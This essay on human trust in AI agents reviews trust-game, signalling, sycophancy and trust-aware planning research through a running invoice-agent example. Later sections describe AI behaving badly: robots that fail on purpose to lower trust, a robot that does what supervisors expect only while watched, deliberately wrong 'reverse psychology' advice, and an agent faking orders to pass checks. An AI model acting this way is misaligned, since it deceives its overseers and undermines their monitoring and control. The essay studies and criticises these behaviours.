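A person who knows that someone is counting on them may try harder or may take advantage, whereas a climbing rope is equally strong whether or not the climber trusts it. The invoice agent is more like the person. It reads the owner's instructions, may be able to tell whether anyone will check a payment, and can write things that reassure her. She responds by checking more or less often. Her estimate of 0.913 for the agent's success is therefore safe to act on only if it remains accurate once she acts on it.

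Both sides can gain from cooperating, but Kuipers points out in *Trust and Cooperation* that each is open to exploitation, since the other may put in less than their share or take out more. Cooperation therefore depends on trust when nobody enforces it.

### One round of the trust game

Economists study this problem with the trust game, which Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe introduced in 1995. *Monte Carlo Planning method estimates planning horizons during interactive social exchange* (Hula, Montague and Dayan, 2018) analyses a version in which an investor receives 20 dollars and can send any part of it to a trustee. The experimenter triples whatever the investor sends, and the trustee then decides how much to send back.

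If the investor sends all 20 dollars, the trustee has 60, and an even split leaves each of them with 30. But a trustee who cares only about money and will never meet the investor again keeps all 60. An investor who foresees this sends nothing, and the pair end up with 20 dollars between them.

Suppose the investor thinks the trustee will split evenly with probability p and otherwise keep everything. Each dollar sent comes back as $1.50 with probability p, so the investor profits on average only if p is above two thirds.

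Real trustees are often more generous than the selfish one. Many split the money evenly even in the last of ten rounds, when generosity can no longer buy them anything. Hula and colleagues explain this with a formula from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, in which people dislike being better off than their partner:

value to the trustee = own money − α × (own money − partner's money)

The second term counts only when the trustee is ahead. The number α measures what Hula and colleagues call guilt. For an investment of 20 dollars, the formula gives these values:

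| Trustee returns | Trustee keeps | Value at α = 0 | Value at α = 0.4 | Value at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $60 | 60 | 36 | 0 |
| $10 | $50 | 50 | 34 | 10 |
| $20 | $40 | 40 | 32 | 20 |
| $30 | $30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| $40 | $20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Each dollar returned costs the trustee a dollar and narrows the gap by two, so returning money is worthwhile when α is above one half. A trustee with an α of 0.4 still does best by keeping everything, but only by a small margin. Players in the model choose with some randomness, and at its settings this trustee would return nothing about half the time and split the money evenly about 7 per cent of the time.

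### Repetition and reputation

A selfish trustee may behave well if there is more money to come. Suppose the investor sends 20 dollars every round until the trustee cheats, and nothing after that. If c is the chance that another round follows, a trustee who always splits evenly expects to earn 30 + 30c + 30c² + … = 30/(1 − c) dollars. A trustee who cheats immediately gets 60 dollars and nothing afterwards, so splitting evenly earns at least as much as cheating if c is at least one half.

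A known final round undermines cooperation. In a ten-round game, a selfish trustee has no reason to return anything in round ten. If the investor is sure of this, she will send nothing in round ten whatever happens in round nine, so the trustee has no reason to be honest in round nine either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Cooperation can survive if the investor thinks the trustee might be fair, because even a selfish trustee then gains by acting fairly for a while. A trustee who splits evenly for nine rounds and then keeps everything makes 330 dollars, compared with 60 for cheating in the first round. The investor ends up with 270, still more than the 200 from never sending anything.

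Reputation has the same effect when the partners change. Suppose a trustee meets a new investor each round, and each investor has a chance q of knowing about any past cheating. Those who know send nothing, and the rest send everything. A trustee who always cheats can expect 60 dollars now and 60 × (1 − q) in each later round. Honesty earns at least as much as cheating if c × q is at least one half. With a 90 per cent chance of another round, at least five investors in nine have to know about the cheating.

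This calculation applies poorly to the invoice agent, because the agent may remember nothing of its last run and earns nothing from the next one. Its vendor can lose future business, but only over failures that customers notice and talk about, so a wrong payment that nobody detects does not harm the vendor's reputation.

Kuipers worries about agents that choose actions by an overly simple measure of success. If the measure leaves out trust and the welfare of others, the agent will exploit a partner who has made themselves vulnerable, and if such agents are common, people become less willing to cooperate with anyone. In the repeated game, part of the problem seems to be that the measure counts too few rounds. Counting more rounds only partly fixes this, because the agent would still cheat whenever it expected the relationship to end or others not to find out.

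Kuipers also regards cooperation under a credible threat of punishment as coerced, because the threat removes the risk of exploitation. An investor who counts only on the trustee's wish for more business also relies on a sanction, as the sexist employer's staff did. But the investor still trusts in the thin sense as long as some risk remains.

### Inferring what a player is like

A trustee who returns a lot early on may dislike inequality, or may be preparing to keep everything later. Hula and colleagues tried to tell such players apart from their moves over ten rounds. Their model describes each player by three features:

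- Guilt, with an α of 0, 0.4 or 1.
- Planning horizon, which is how many rounds ahead the player thinks: none, two or seven.
- Depth of reasoning about the partner. At the lowest level, players ask what type the partner is. At the next level, they also ask what type the partner takes them for, and above that, what the partner believes they think of the partner.

Each player starts out thinking the three guilt types equally likely and revises this after every move.

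In simulations, far-sighted trustees often began by "coaxing", or returning more than an even split to draw out larger investments. When a trustee with an α of 0.4 did this to an investor who reasoned at the lowest level, the investor mistook the trustee for a fair one until near the end. An investor who reasoned more deeply and planned far ahead reduced its investments soon after the returns fell. A deeper-reasoning investor who planned only two rounds ahead still lost out for almost the whole game to a trustee who planned seven rounds ahead. Trustees with short horizons were poor at deceiving investors because they took their gains too early.

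Hula and colleagues then fitted the model to games played by 195 pairs of people. The fitted model gave people's actual moves a probability of about 0.31 (geometric mean), for both investors and trustees, compared with 0.20 for random guessing among the model's five possible moves. This is a real improvement, especially for trustees, whose moves an earlier model limited to two-round planning had predicted hardly better than chance, but it leaves much of what people did unexplained.

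The investors were all healthy volunteers, while the trustees came from several groups. Trustees with a diagnosis of borderline personality disorder, a condition that often disturbs close relationships, had lower estimated guilt than anonymous healthy trustees. Investors who had briefly met their trustee beforehand seemed to reason less deeply about them than investors paired with strangers did. Hula and colleagues suggest that these investors worried less about being deceived.

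The estimates for one player also depend on the other player. When far-sighted simulated investors faced an impulsive trustee, the method often classified them as short-sighted, because planning ahead gained them nothing. A record of how someone behaves with one partner may therefore be a poor guide to how they would behave with another. Similarly, an artificial agent that has paid invoices correctly for a careful owner may not do so for a careless one.

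### Ability, benevolence and integrity

People outside laboratories judge each other's character and rarely fit models to each other's moves. The most widely used account of how they judge it comes from a 1995 paper by the management researchers Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman. *How Should an AI Trust its Human Teammates?* (Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman, 2024) quotes the paper's three grounds for thinking someone trustworthy. Ability is the set of skills that gives someone influence in a particular area. Benevolence is the extent to which the trustee seems to want to do good to the trustor, apart from any selfish motive. Integrity means that the trustee holds to principles the trustor finds acceptable.

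Benevolence and integrity are easy to confuse because both can produce the same act. A trustee in the trust game may return half the money out of concern for this investor or because they always split evenly. A trustee acting out of concern might return less to a different investor. If a struggling supplier asked the invoice agent to pay early, an agent that was benevolent towards the supplier might agree, while one with integrity would follow the firm's payment rules. Ability, benevolence and integrity all bear on whether a trustee will do the task, and ability also bears on whether it can.

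It is less obvious that people apply moral grounds for trust to machines. In *Could Generative Language Models Have Moral Trustworthiness?*, Malle reports a study in which people sorted 41 words and phrases about trust into as many groups as they liked. Nearly three quarters made four or more groups. The combined results formed five clusters: competent, reliable, ethical, transparent and benevolent. Malle calls the first two performance trust and the other three moral trust.

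The sorting task shows how people divide up a vocabulary, but they might never apply half of it to a robot. Malle's other findings are more relevant. People's trust in robots and AI, like their trust in humans, responds to evidence about particular dimensions. About 20 per cent of people decline to judge robots on moral trustworthiness, and they decline more often when the robot is simpler or looks simpler. The rest are willing to judge, though Ryan would call that a mistake. A designer who improves only a robot's performance may therefore leave most users' moral doubts unchanged.

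### Signs and hidden qualities

Nobody can observe benevolence or ability directly. Falcone, Piunti and colleagues, in *From Manifesta to Krypta*, call these qualities krypta and their visible signs manifesta, borrowing the terms from Michael Bacharach and Diego Gambetta. A patient who has never met their surgeon infers the surgeon's skill and caution from the job title and the setting. An observer uses such signs to place a stranger in a category, and infers from the category what the stranger is probably like.

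Falcone and colleagues tested how much this helps in a simulation with 100 medical workers. In each of 200 rounds, trustors chose a worker for a task such as a dental operation, and scored 1 if they picked the best one available. Trustors who chose at random averaged 0.52. Those who used only their own past results averaged 0.76, because they spent about 100 rounds trying every worker once. Those who used only categories averaged 0.86, although they could not tell a good dentist from the best one. Trustors who used both categories and experience averaged 0.98 and needed only about 25 rounds to settle.

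Categories helped less when the task pointed to no particular profession. For treating an infection, trustors who used categories alone scored 0.92, and adding experience did not improve their score. When working conditions varied widely, the score for the dental operation fell to 0.86 for trustors who relied on categories and experience, while those who combined categories with information about the conditions scored 0.92.

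The simulation assumes that signs are never deceptive. In practice, some people benefit from displaying signs of qualities they lack, and how many do so depends on how hard the signs are to fake. Suppose half of all invoice agents reliably match invoices to orders. Nine in ten of the reliable agents show a certain sign, and so does one in ten of the others. An agent that shows the sign is then reliable with a probability of 90 per cent. If the sign becomes easy enough to fake that eight in ten of the unreliable agents show it too, the probability drops to 53 per cent, even though the reliable agents have not changed. That is barely above the 50 per cent chance that an agent picked at random is reliable.

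A language model can produce assurances, as signs of trustworthiness, with almost no effort, so the owner does better to check the log, provided the agent cannot edit it. But a sign that requires a sacrifice can also mislead if the reward is large enough. For example, a coaxing trustee who returns 40 dollars instead of 30 gives up 10 dollars, then more than recovers it later by keeping all 60 in a single round.

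### Warmth, liking and trust

Friendliness is one of the easiest signs for chatbots to produce, and critics worry that it makes people trust chatbots too much. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) tested this in two experiments, reported in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*. In the first, 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with GPT-4o for about four minutes on everyday subjects such as food. When asked what had made it seem human or not, 32 per cent mentioned the flow of the conversation and 22.5 per cent mentioned the speed of its replies. Fewer than one in 200 mentioned consciousness, morality or a soul.

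In the second experiment, 2,400 people in six countries each talked to one of four versions of a chatbot. Two versions had a human name and icon, an informal tone and varying reply times. Two had instructions to be warm and empathetic and to ask friendly follow-up questions. One version had both sets of features and one had neither. Participants then played one round of the trust game with the chatbot, starting with 100 points that were worth real money. They also reported how much they trusted it.

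Participants rated the version with both sets of features about 0.4 points more humanlike on a five-point scale than the plainest one, and they sent it more messages. But they entrusted it with almost the same number of points, and the experimenters could rule out all but a small average difference. Self-reported trust did not rise significantly either. Participants also did not think the friendlier chatbot was more competent, which Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest may explain the lack of a clear increase in trust.

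The averages may hide differences between countries. In Brazil, humanlike design raised self-reported trust and made people more likely to see the chatbot as a friend. In Japan, the version with the human name and informal style, but without the added warmth, lowered both. Each version had only about 100 participants per country, so these results are tentative.

The experiment shows that people can enjoy a chatbot's company more without trusting it more with their money. Whether the amount sent is a good measure of trust is a separate question. However, the instructions stated that the AI's goal was to maximise its own points, which gave participants a good reason to send little even if they enjoyed the conversation. A chat about cooking also gives no evidence of how the chatbot divides money. The result is therefore weaker evidence about medical or financial advice, where users have no such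 warning and the conversation itself contains the advice.

*A race to belief* (Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas, 2025) looks at how the subject of a question affects whom people turn to. The researchers gave 102 Colombian students 30 imaginary situations, some calling for factual information and some for personal advice. The students moved a slider between an AI system and a human to show which they would consult.

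The analysis used a drift-diffusion model, which treats a decision as noisy evidence building up until it reaches one of two boundaries. The drift rate, which is the speed and direction of the build-up, was towards the AI in factual situations (−1.26) and towards the human in social situations (0.70). The starting point, which represents a bias towards one answer, was 0.52, close to the neutral value of 0.5. The pattern looks more like a judgement about what each informant is good for than a general liking for chatbots, which would have favoured them in all 30 situations.

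Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas go further and suggest that the fast drift towards AI reflects low vigilance, which could explain why trust in AI collapses after errors. Their experiment cannot show this because students never received an answer, right or wrong. It also measured which of two informants students preferred, and a student might distrust both. The AI was always on the left of the screen, which makes the neutral starting point harder to interpret. They report a correlation of 0.74 between drift rates and slider positions as support for the model, but the choices used in the model came from the same slider, so some agreement was expected.

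In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*, Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested whether friendliness affects how well a chatbot performs, which neither experiment above did. They rewrote the replies in real conversations to sound warmer while keeping the content, and trained five language models on the result. They then compared the warm models with the originals on factual questions, medical questions and resistance to false claims.

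The warm models gave wrong answers about 7 percentage points more often on average. The gap grew to about 11 points when the user's message included a false belief, and was also larger when the user sounded sad. Models trained the same way on colder replies did not show this decline in accuracy, so retraining itself was probably not the cause.

This study measured the models' accuracy, not users' trust in them. It shows that warmth, a sign of benevolence, can reduce a model's ability. A user who takes warmth as evidence of good advice would then be worse off than one who ignores it, especially when upset and mistaken. The models are old, and better training may reduce the trade-off. Until a developer shows that it does, warmth is no reason to trust a chatbot's answers.

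### An agent's trust in people

An agent that works with people also has to judge how trustworthy they are for a task. Centeio Jorge (2026) calls this belief "artificial trust" in *Modelling Artificial Trust for Effective Human-AI Teamwork*, a doctoral dissertation from Delft University of Technology. In one example, an artificial agent advises a human driver and takes over the car when it detects danger, so it has to judge whether the driver will act safely. A driver who trusts the agent follows its advice more carefully, which leads the agent to judge the driver more trustworthy.

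Centeio Jorge and colleagues first tried to find signs of ability, benevolence and integrity that an agent could observe. In their online experiment, 54 people spent ten minutes fetching products in a simulated supermarket for two artificial agents, X and Z. Participants could choose which agent to help, give up on a task, or lie by pressing "Collected" without having the product. A lie earned the participant 10 points, as much as an honest success, but lost the team 5.

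To create variety, the experimenters let one group see every product from a distance, asked another to imagine being friends with X, and told a third to imagine earning money for their personal score. A fourth group had no special instructions. The program recorded speed as a sign of ability, favouring X as a sign of benevolence, and lies and abandoned tasks as signs of a lack of integrity.

Only some of the signs were useful. Participants' ratings of their own trustworthiness towards X correlated at 0.5 with the share of X's requests they fulfilled, and self-rated benevolence correlated at 0.3 with favouring X. The signs of integrity were almost uninformative because hardly anyone lied or gave up. This may reflect the participants' integrity, but they were also on a call with the experimenter. When asked about their goals, 39 of 50 said they had tried to collect as many products as possible,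 and about half said they had chosen the easiest ones. Some did not see the agents as teammates.

Centeio Jorge concluded that people's choices in such tasks depend more on costs and benefits than on their relationship with the agent, and turned to competence and willingness instead. In a later experiment, 72 people rescued victims in a simulated disaster with two virtual robots. One robot divided the areas according to which tasks the participant was willing to do, and the other divided them equally by effort. Participants made an average of 0.37 changes to the first robot's plan and 1.20 to the second's. Of the 64 who had expressed a preference between tasks, 56 per cent would rather work with the first robot again and 25 per cent with the second.

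The preferences were partly artificial, because the experimenters slowed participants down in water, played a beeping noise there, and told them they disliked it. Participants wanted the robots to consider their willingness only when the task was not critical, and they put efficiency first in an emergency.

A larger difficulty is that nobody has a true value of a person's trustworthiness to compare with the agent's estimate. Researchers who define trustworthiness, choose its signs and design the task may end up confirming their own assumptions. The estimate can also change what it measures. If the invoice agent decides that a staff member checks carelessly and stops sending her difficult invoices, she gets no chance to prove the agent wrong. Knowing who checks carefully helps a well-behaved agent send each invoice to the right person, but a badly behaved agent could use the same knowledge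 to find the person least likely to notice.

### Repairing trust after a failure

The agent will eventually pay the wrong amount, and the owner will have to decide whether to keep using it. Most research on repairing trust comes from experiments between people. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (2004), Peter Kim and colleagues showed participants an interview with a job applicant accused of filing an incorrect tax return. An apology restored more trust than a denial when the applicant was accused of not knowing the rules, but a denial worked better when the accusation was deliberate misreporting. A likely reason is that people forgive a single mistake because competent people make mistakes too, but take a single dishonest act, which an apology confirms, as proof of a dishonest character.

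In *Promises and Lies* (2006), Maurice Schweitzer and colleagues used a repeated trust game in which the partner at first returned nothing. Trust recovered after a series of fair returns, and a promise to do better sped up the recovery. When the partner had also lied about what they would do, trust never fully recovered, even after an apology, a promise and fair returns. If people judge agents similarly, an owner will forgive an agent more easily for misreading an invoice than for falsely reporting that it had checked the invoice.

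Experiments suggest that what a robot says after a mistake can help repair trust, but only to a limited extent. In *Timing Is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (2015), Paul Robinette and colleagues had a robot guide people badly and then offer to lead them out of a simulated emergency. An apology or promise worked better when people were deciding whether to follow the robot again than straight after its mistake. In *Three Strikes and You Are Out!* (2023), Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert had a robot make repeated errors in a shared task and respond with apologies, denials, explanations or promises. None fully restored people's trust in the robot.

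These experiments all measure whether trust returns, but its return is desirable only if the trustee deserves it. An employee who apologises may remember the mistake, but a language-model agent can apologise convincingly and begin its next run with no memory of it, so its apology should count for very little. The owner has better grounds for trusting the agent again if the vendor can identify the cause, change the system, and show that it now handles the same invoice and similar ones correctly.

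## Planning: trusting an agent to choose the steps

A test on past invoices is most informative when the owner decides what the agent does with each one. Suppose she writes, "Pay Harlow Paper 1,250 dollars on Friday, to the account ending 4471." The agent may fail to pay or get a detail wrong, but she can check the bank statement against her instruction. If she writes, "Get this month's invoices paid," she also trusts the agent to choose the actions, and she can't tell from her instruction what the statement should show.

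Say Harlow's invoice gives a new account number. The agent could pay the old account or the new one, ask the owner, write to the address on file, or write to the address printed on the invoice (which belongs to the forger if the invoice is forged). If no order matches, it could hold the invoice or create an order to match it. If the amount exceeds the bank's limit, it could split the payment in two. With five options at each of six steps, there are 15,625 possible routes. Most are silly or harmless, but the owner can't read them all to find the ones she should forbid.

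Forbidding particular actions offers limited protection because, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out, the information needed to judge an action may lie outside it. The invoice agent has to read emails from suppliers, update their bank details and send payments. If the new details come from a fraudulent email, these permitted actions together send the firm's money to a thief, and checking the payment alone would not reveal the fraud.

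The risk of failure also grows with the length of a plan. If an agent has a 99 per cent chance of completing each of ten independent steps, it has a 90.4 per cent chance of completing them all, slightly below the level at which unchecked delegation breaks even. An agent can also carry out a bad plan flawlessly, so the owner needs some idea of its goals and beliefs, as well as how often its actions succeed.

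### Three models of one task

Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *A Mental Model Based Framework of Trust*, build a theory of trust from such ideas. A model, in their sense, is a description from which someone can work out a plan. It gives the starting situation, the goal, and the available actions with their conditions, effects and costs. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal, and the best plan is the cheapest one. The theory uses three kinds of model:

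- The agent's own model, which determines what it does.
- The models that the person thinks the agent may have, each with a probability.
- The person's own idea of how the task should be done, whatever the agent can do. It may come from experience, from watching others or from office rules, and it may be mistaken.

The person's idea of the task supplies the contract, a term the theory shares with Jacovi and Miller. Trust rises with the probability that the person gives to the agent's keeping the contract, which is a weighted sum over the models in the person's head:

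P(contract kept) = sum over models of P(contract kept if the agent has this model) × P(the agent has this model)

The owner might consider three possibilities for her invoice agent:

| What the agent may be like | Owner's probability | Chance of a correct payment | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches every invoice to an order | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.693 |
| Skips the match when the order file is slow | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.170 |
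| Pays whatever the invoice says | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.060 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.923 |

Her trust changes when her probabilities do. Suppose she looks at the log for a day when the file was slow and finds that the agent opened it anyway. She thinks the careful agent would do this 95 per cent of the time, the impatient one 30 per cent and the careless one never. By Bayes' rule, the careful model now has a probability of 0.917 and the impatient one 0.083, and the sum rises to 0.978. She has learned more from this one well-chosen check than she would have from a batch of correct payments on easy days, but the sum is still below the 0.9875 at which she could stop checking.

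This updating works only on models she has already thought of. Her table doesn't include an agent that creates its own orders to make the match succeed, so no amount of evidence can raise that model's probability. Zahedi and colleagues assume that the person's set includes at least some models that would produce roughly the plan the person has in mind. They don't need to assume that the set covers bad surprises, but the owner would benefit from reserving some probability for them.

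On this theory, trust is at an appropriate level when the person's probability that the agent will keep the contract equals the agent's actual probability of keeping it. If the agent is the impatient kind, its actual probability is 0.85, and the owner's 0.923 is overtrust. But the condition compares only the overall probabilities. An owner who thought the agent was equally likely to be one that succeeds 99 per cent of the time or one that succeeds 71 per cent of the time would also arrive at 0.85. Her trust would be at the appropriate level even though neither of her models was true, and she would have no reason to look at what happens when the file is slow.

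Zahedi and colleagues connect their models to the kinds of information on which, according to Lee and See, people base their trust in automation:

- Performance is what the agent can do, and corresponds to the actions available in a model.
- Purpose is what the agent is for, and corresponds to the goal, which includes both the agent's own goal and the one the person gave it.
- Process is how the agent works. It corresponds to how closely the best plan in the model matches the plan the person would like to see, measured by the difference in cost.

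The match for process falls exponentially as the difference in cost between the plan and the expected one grows. With a sensitivity of 0.5, a plan that costs four units more than the expected one gets a weight of about 0.14, compared with 1 for a plan of equal cost. Cost seems a poor stand-in for procedure, because an agent that paid suppliers from the owner's personal account might take as many steps as one that used the firm's.

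### The clumsy robot

To test the theory, Zahedi and colleagues had 123 people play technology buyers whose company was considering a robot. Participants read about a task and the robots they might encounter, then filled in a trust questionnaire. They then watched one video and filled in the questionnaire again. The table shows the change in total trust, in standard deviations.

| Scenario | Positive video | Change | Negative video | Change |
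|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance: put a heavy block on another | Robot lifts the block | +1.14 | Robot fails to lift it and stops | −1.47 |
| Process: put a purple block in a bowl the easiest way | Robot takes a block within easy reach | +0.97 | Robot moves red blocks aside to get at a buried purple one | +0.65 |
| Purpose: help a friend win a stacking contest | Robot stacks the friend's blocks | +0.66 | Robot stacks the rival's blocks | −0.15 |

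The positive videos all raised trust, and seeing the robot fail to lift the block lowered it sharply. Seeing the robot succeed in a clumsy way also raised trust (p = 0.02), even though the experimenters had told participants that the robot should do the job in the easiest way. Participants' view of its performance improved by 1.21 standard deviations, while their view of its process hardly changed. Many had presumably wondered whether the robot could do the job at all, and the video showed that it could.

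Zahedi and colleagues conclude that process matters less when the robot performs well. This result fits their theory if the contract was to get the block into the bowl, but if the contract was to do so in the easiest way, trust should have fallen. Because the theory lets each person set the contract, it can explain either outcome afterwards, which makes it hard to refute.

The small effect of seeing the robot help the rival is more surprising, and it was not statistically significant. Only 18 people watched that video. The questionnaire may also have failed to capture the effect, because its items about purpose ask whether the robot will complete its task when one cannot be sure of it, and a robot that stacks the rival's blocks has still completed a task.

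The example of the clumsy robot should worry the owner, because she sees that the suppliers were paid but seldom sees how. If the agent has been creating the missing orders itself, a month of paid invoices will still raise her trust in it.

### Trust as a hidden variable

An agent can also use a model of the person's trust when it plans. The usual tool is a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical model of repeated choice when some relevant information is hidden. It specifies the possible states of the world, the available actions, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the reward for each result. Because the agent cannot see the whole state, it assigns a probability to each possible state, updates these probabilities after every observation, and picks the action with the highest expected reward over the rest of the task.

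Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, built such a process for a robot arm that clears a table, with the person's trust in the robot as the hidden part of the state. The table holds three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. Whenever the robot reaches for an object, the person can let it continue or step in and move the object themselves. The robot has to infer the person's trust, without asking, from what the person does and how its own attempts have turned out.

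The process needs a rule for how trust changes and another for how trust affects behaviour. Chen and colleagues estimated both from 222 people who watched videos of the robot online and rated their trust from 1 to 7 after each move. In their model, new trust is a multiple of old trust plus a constant and some noise, with different numbers for each event, such as dropping the glass. Trust rose after successes and fell after failures, and the people who trusted the robot most lost the most trust when it failed.

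For behaviour, trust determines b, the person's estimate of the chance that the robot will succeed, and

chance of letting the robot continue = S(b × reward for success + (1 − b) × reward for failure)

where S(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. The first three rows below give the rewards in the experiment. The others apply the formula, with the same b for every object to keep things simple (the fitted model has a separate one for each).

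| | Bottle | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chance of letting it continue, b = 0.6 | 65% | 40% | 14% |
| Chance of letting it continue, b = 0.9 | 71% | 80% | 86% |

Low trust matters a lot for the glass but hardly at all for the bottles. A robot that plans ahead therefore starts with the bottles, which people will probably let it handle, and reaches for the glass once its successes have built trust. A robot that doesn't plan ahead goes for the glass first because it carries the highest reward.

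Chen and colleagues compared the two robots with 201 people online and 20 in a laboratory. Neither robot failed in these experiments, so every intervention was unnecessary. Teams with the trust-aware robot scored significantly higher in both experiments. Online, people intervened 54 per cent less often for the can and 31 per cent less often for the glass when working with the trust-aware robot. In the laboratory, nobody stopped it from taking the can, and interventions on the glass fell by 71 per cent.

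The comparison is tilted towards the trust-aware robot, because the other robot moved the objects in about the worst possible order. A robot with a fixed rule to move the safest objects first might have done as well without estimating anybody's trust. The evidence that trust predicts behaviour is also modest. A model with trust fitted the choices only slightly better than one without it (log-likelihoods of −153.4 and −156.4), even though it had more adjustable parameters.

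In one simulation, the robot drops the glass nine times out of ten. Too much trust is now a problem because a person who lets the robot try has an expected reward of 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8, whereas stepping in carries no penalty. Chen and colleagues also let the robot fail on purpose, cut the reward for a bottle to 0.3, and computed the best policy. Under this policy, the robot reaches for the can first to see whether the person steps in. If the person does, trust is already low and the robot goes on to the glass. If not, the robot deliberately fails with the bottles until trust has dropped far enough for the person to step in when it reaches for the glass.

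A robot programmed to maximise trust would never do this. It reaches for the glass first, when people trust it least and are most likely to step in. A failure at that point reduces trust less than a later one would. But the robot does nothing to warn a person who trusts it too much from the start. Over 10,000 simulated runs, it averaged −1.65 points, compared with −1.36 for the robot that maximised the team's score.

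These runs do not show that real people would respond to the deliberate failures as the model predicts. The problem also arises partly because the robot in this set-up cannot speak and has to try every object. The invoice agent can write "I often misread handwritten invoices, please check this one", which does less harm than deliberately failing at three easy payments.

*Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) models a robot that plans its movements while a person decides whether to take over. It uses the same structure, combining a rule for how incidents change trust with a rule for how trust changes behaviour.

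### When to do what people expect

An agent's best plan can look wrong to the person watching. *Trust-Aware Planning* (Zahedi and Sreedharan, 2023) gives the example of a Mars rover that can carry several samples at once, supervised by an astronaut who thinks it must empty its store after each one. The rover can empty its store each time, which takes extra time, or skip this and risk the astronaut stopping it. It can also explain that its store has room.

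In one model, a supervisor oversees a robot through a series of tasks and watches less often as trust grows. The robot knows the current level of trust, which the supervisor might report after each task. Following the expected plan always raises trust by one level. An unexpected plan also raises it if the supervisor isn't watching and the robot completes the task. If the supervisor sees the robot following an unexpected plan, trust stays the same or falls, depending on how odd the plan looks, and the supervisor may stop the robot before it finishes.

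From their participants' choices, Zahedi and Sreedharan estimated that people watch the robot with a probability of 0.72 at the lowest of four trust levels, and 0.64, 0.52 and 0.23 at the next three. On one of their maps, the route people expect has a cost of 12 for the robot, and the robot's own best route has a cost of 6. If being stopped has a total cost of 23, including the abandoned job, the robot's best route has an expected cost of 6 × 0.28 + 23 × 0.72, or about 18, at the lowest level of trust, and about 10 at the highest. A robot that considered only the present task would therefore take the route people expect until trust reached the top level. A robot that plans further ahead also considers how each choice affects later supervision. In most of the settings they tried, such a robot followed the plan people expect at the two lower trust levels and the lower-cost plan at the two upper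 levels.

In a test of this policy, 79 people, mostly students, supervised a simulated robot for ten rounds. They could watch the robot or label images for extra points, but they lost points if it failed while they were not watching. Their map differed from the robot's, so the robot's shortest route often looked impossible to them. By the last round, trust on a scale from 0 to 1 averaged 0.74 with the trust-aware robot, 0.55 with one that chose between the plans at random, and 0.39 with one that always took its lowest-cost route. A robot that always did the expected thing gained at least as much trust as the trust-aware robot, but its average total cost was 3,170, compared with 156.

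Much of that last gap reflects how the experimenters set the costs. On the fourth map, the expected route had a cost of 500 and the lower-cost route 19, so a robot that always took the expected route incurred a large extra cost each time it met that map. Zahedi and Sreedharan also excluded participants who had watched in three rounds or fewer. These probably included some of the most trusting people, whom a supervisor-avoiding plan would affect most.

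### An agent that manages its supervisor

The obvious objection is that such a robot manages its supervisor by doing what the supervisor expects while someone is likely to be watching, then switching to something else once monitoring has decreased. A dishonest bookkeeper could follow the same policy, and the coaxing trustees in Hula and colleagues' trust game did. In the experiment, the more efficient route also served the supervisor's goal, but the supervisor's evidence came mostly from the early rounds, when a robot with a dangerous shortcut would have behaved identically. By Jacovi and Miller's test, trust built this way is poorly warranted for the later plans.

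No one has to program such behaviour deliberately. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated a robot that scouts 15 sites and advises a person whether to put on heavy protective gear before entering each one. They define trust as good experience divided by total experience, where each success adds 10 units of good experience and each failure adds 20 units of bad. If the person starts with 100 units of good experience and 50 of bad, trust is 0.67; one success raises it to 0.69, and one failure lowers it to 0.59.

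Guo and colleagues first assumed that people who distrust the robot do the opposite of what it recommends. A thoroughly distrusted robot is then as useful as a trusted one, because it can recommend what it believes is wrong and the person will do the opposite. The bad advice lowers trust further, so the person is more likely to do the opposite next time. Because failures change trust faster than successes do, a moderately trusted robot tries to become distrusted. The reward counted only injuries and lost time, so it did not penalize the robot for lowering trust.

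The manipulation disappeared when Guo and colleagues instead assumed that distrustful people ignore the robot and use their own judgement. That is reassuring only if people really behave that way, and a designer cannot control whether they do. Guo and colleagues also added a reward for advice that turns out to be correct, which was larger at the early sites than at the later ones. This removed most of the manipulation, but it returned at the last site, where trust could bring no later benefit. When trust started low and people did the opposite of what the robot advised, the extra reward also made the team's average result worse, at −833 instead of −768 with an accurate robot.

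When Chen and colleagues' robot drops bottles on purpose, a person watching wrongly concludes that it is bad at handling them. The person may then trust it the right amount with the glass, though for the wrong reason, so the robot could be defended as calibrating trust to its abilities. But the person will also step in needlessly whenever it handles a bottle. The robot also calibrates trust only because doing so happens to raise its score. Guo and colleagues' robot, built on the same principle, drove trust away from its true ability when that raised its score more.

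Zahedi and Sreedharan reply differently, by assuming that the robot's model of the task is correct, in which case complete trust would do no harm. If the model may be wrong, they say the designer should include a chance that the robot fails while unwatched, and a large penalty for failing that way, so that the robot does not encourage more trust than it deserves. This helps with doubts the designer has thought to include, and it depends on the robot having a fair idea of how wrong its model may be.

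Explanation seems a better answer to the objection, because it changes the supervisor's understanding of the task without hiding anything. Once the astronaut knows about the rover's store, they will expect the efficient plan. Explaining takes effort, though, and the robot in this model does it only when the benefit outweighs that effort.

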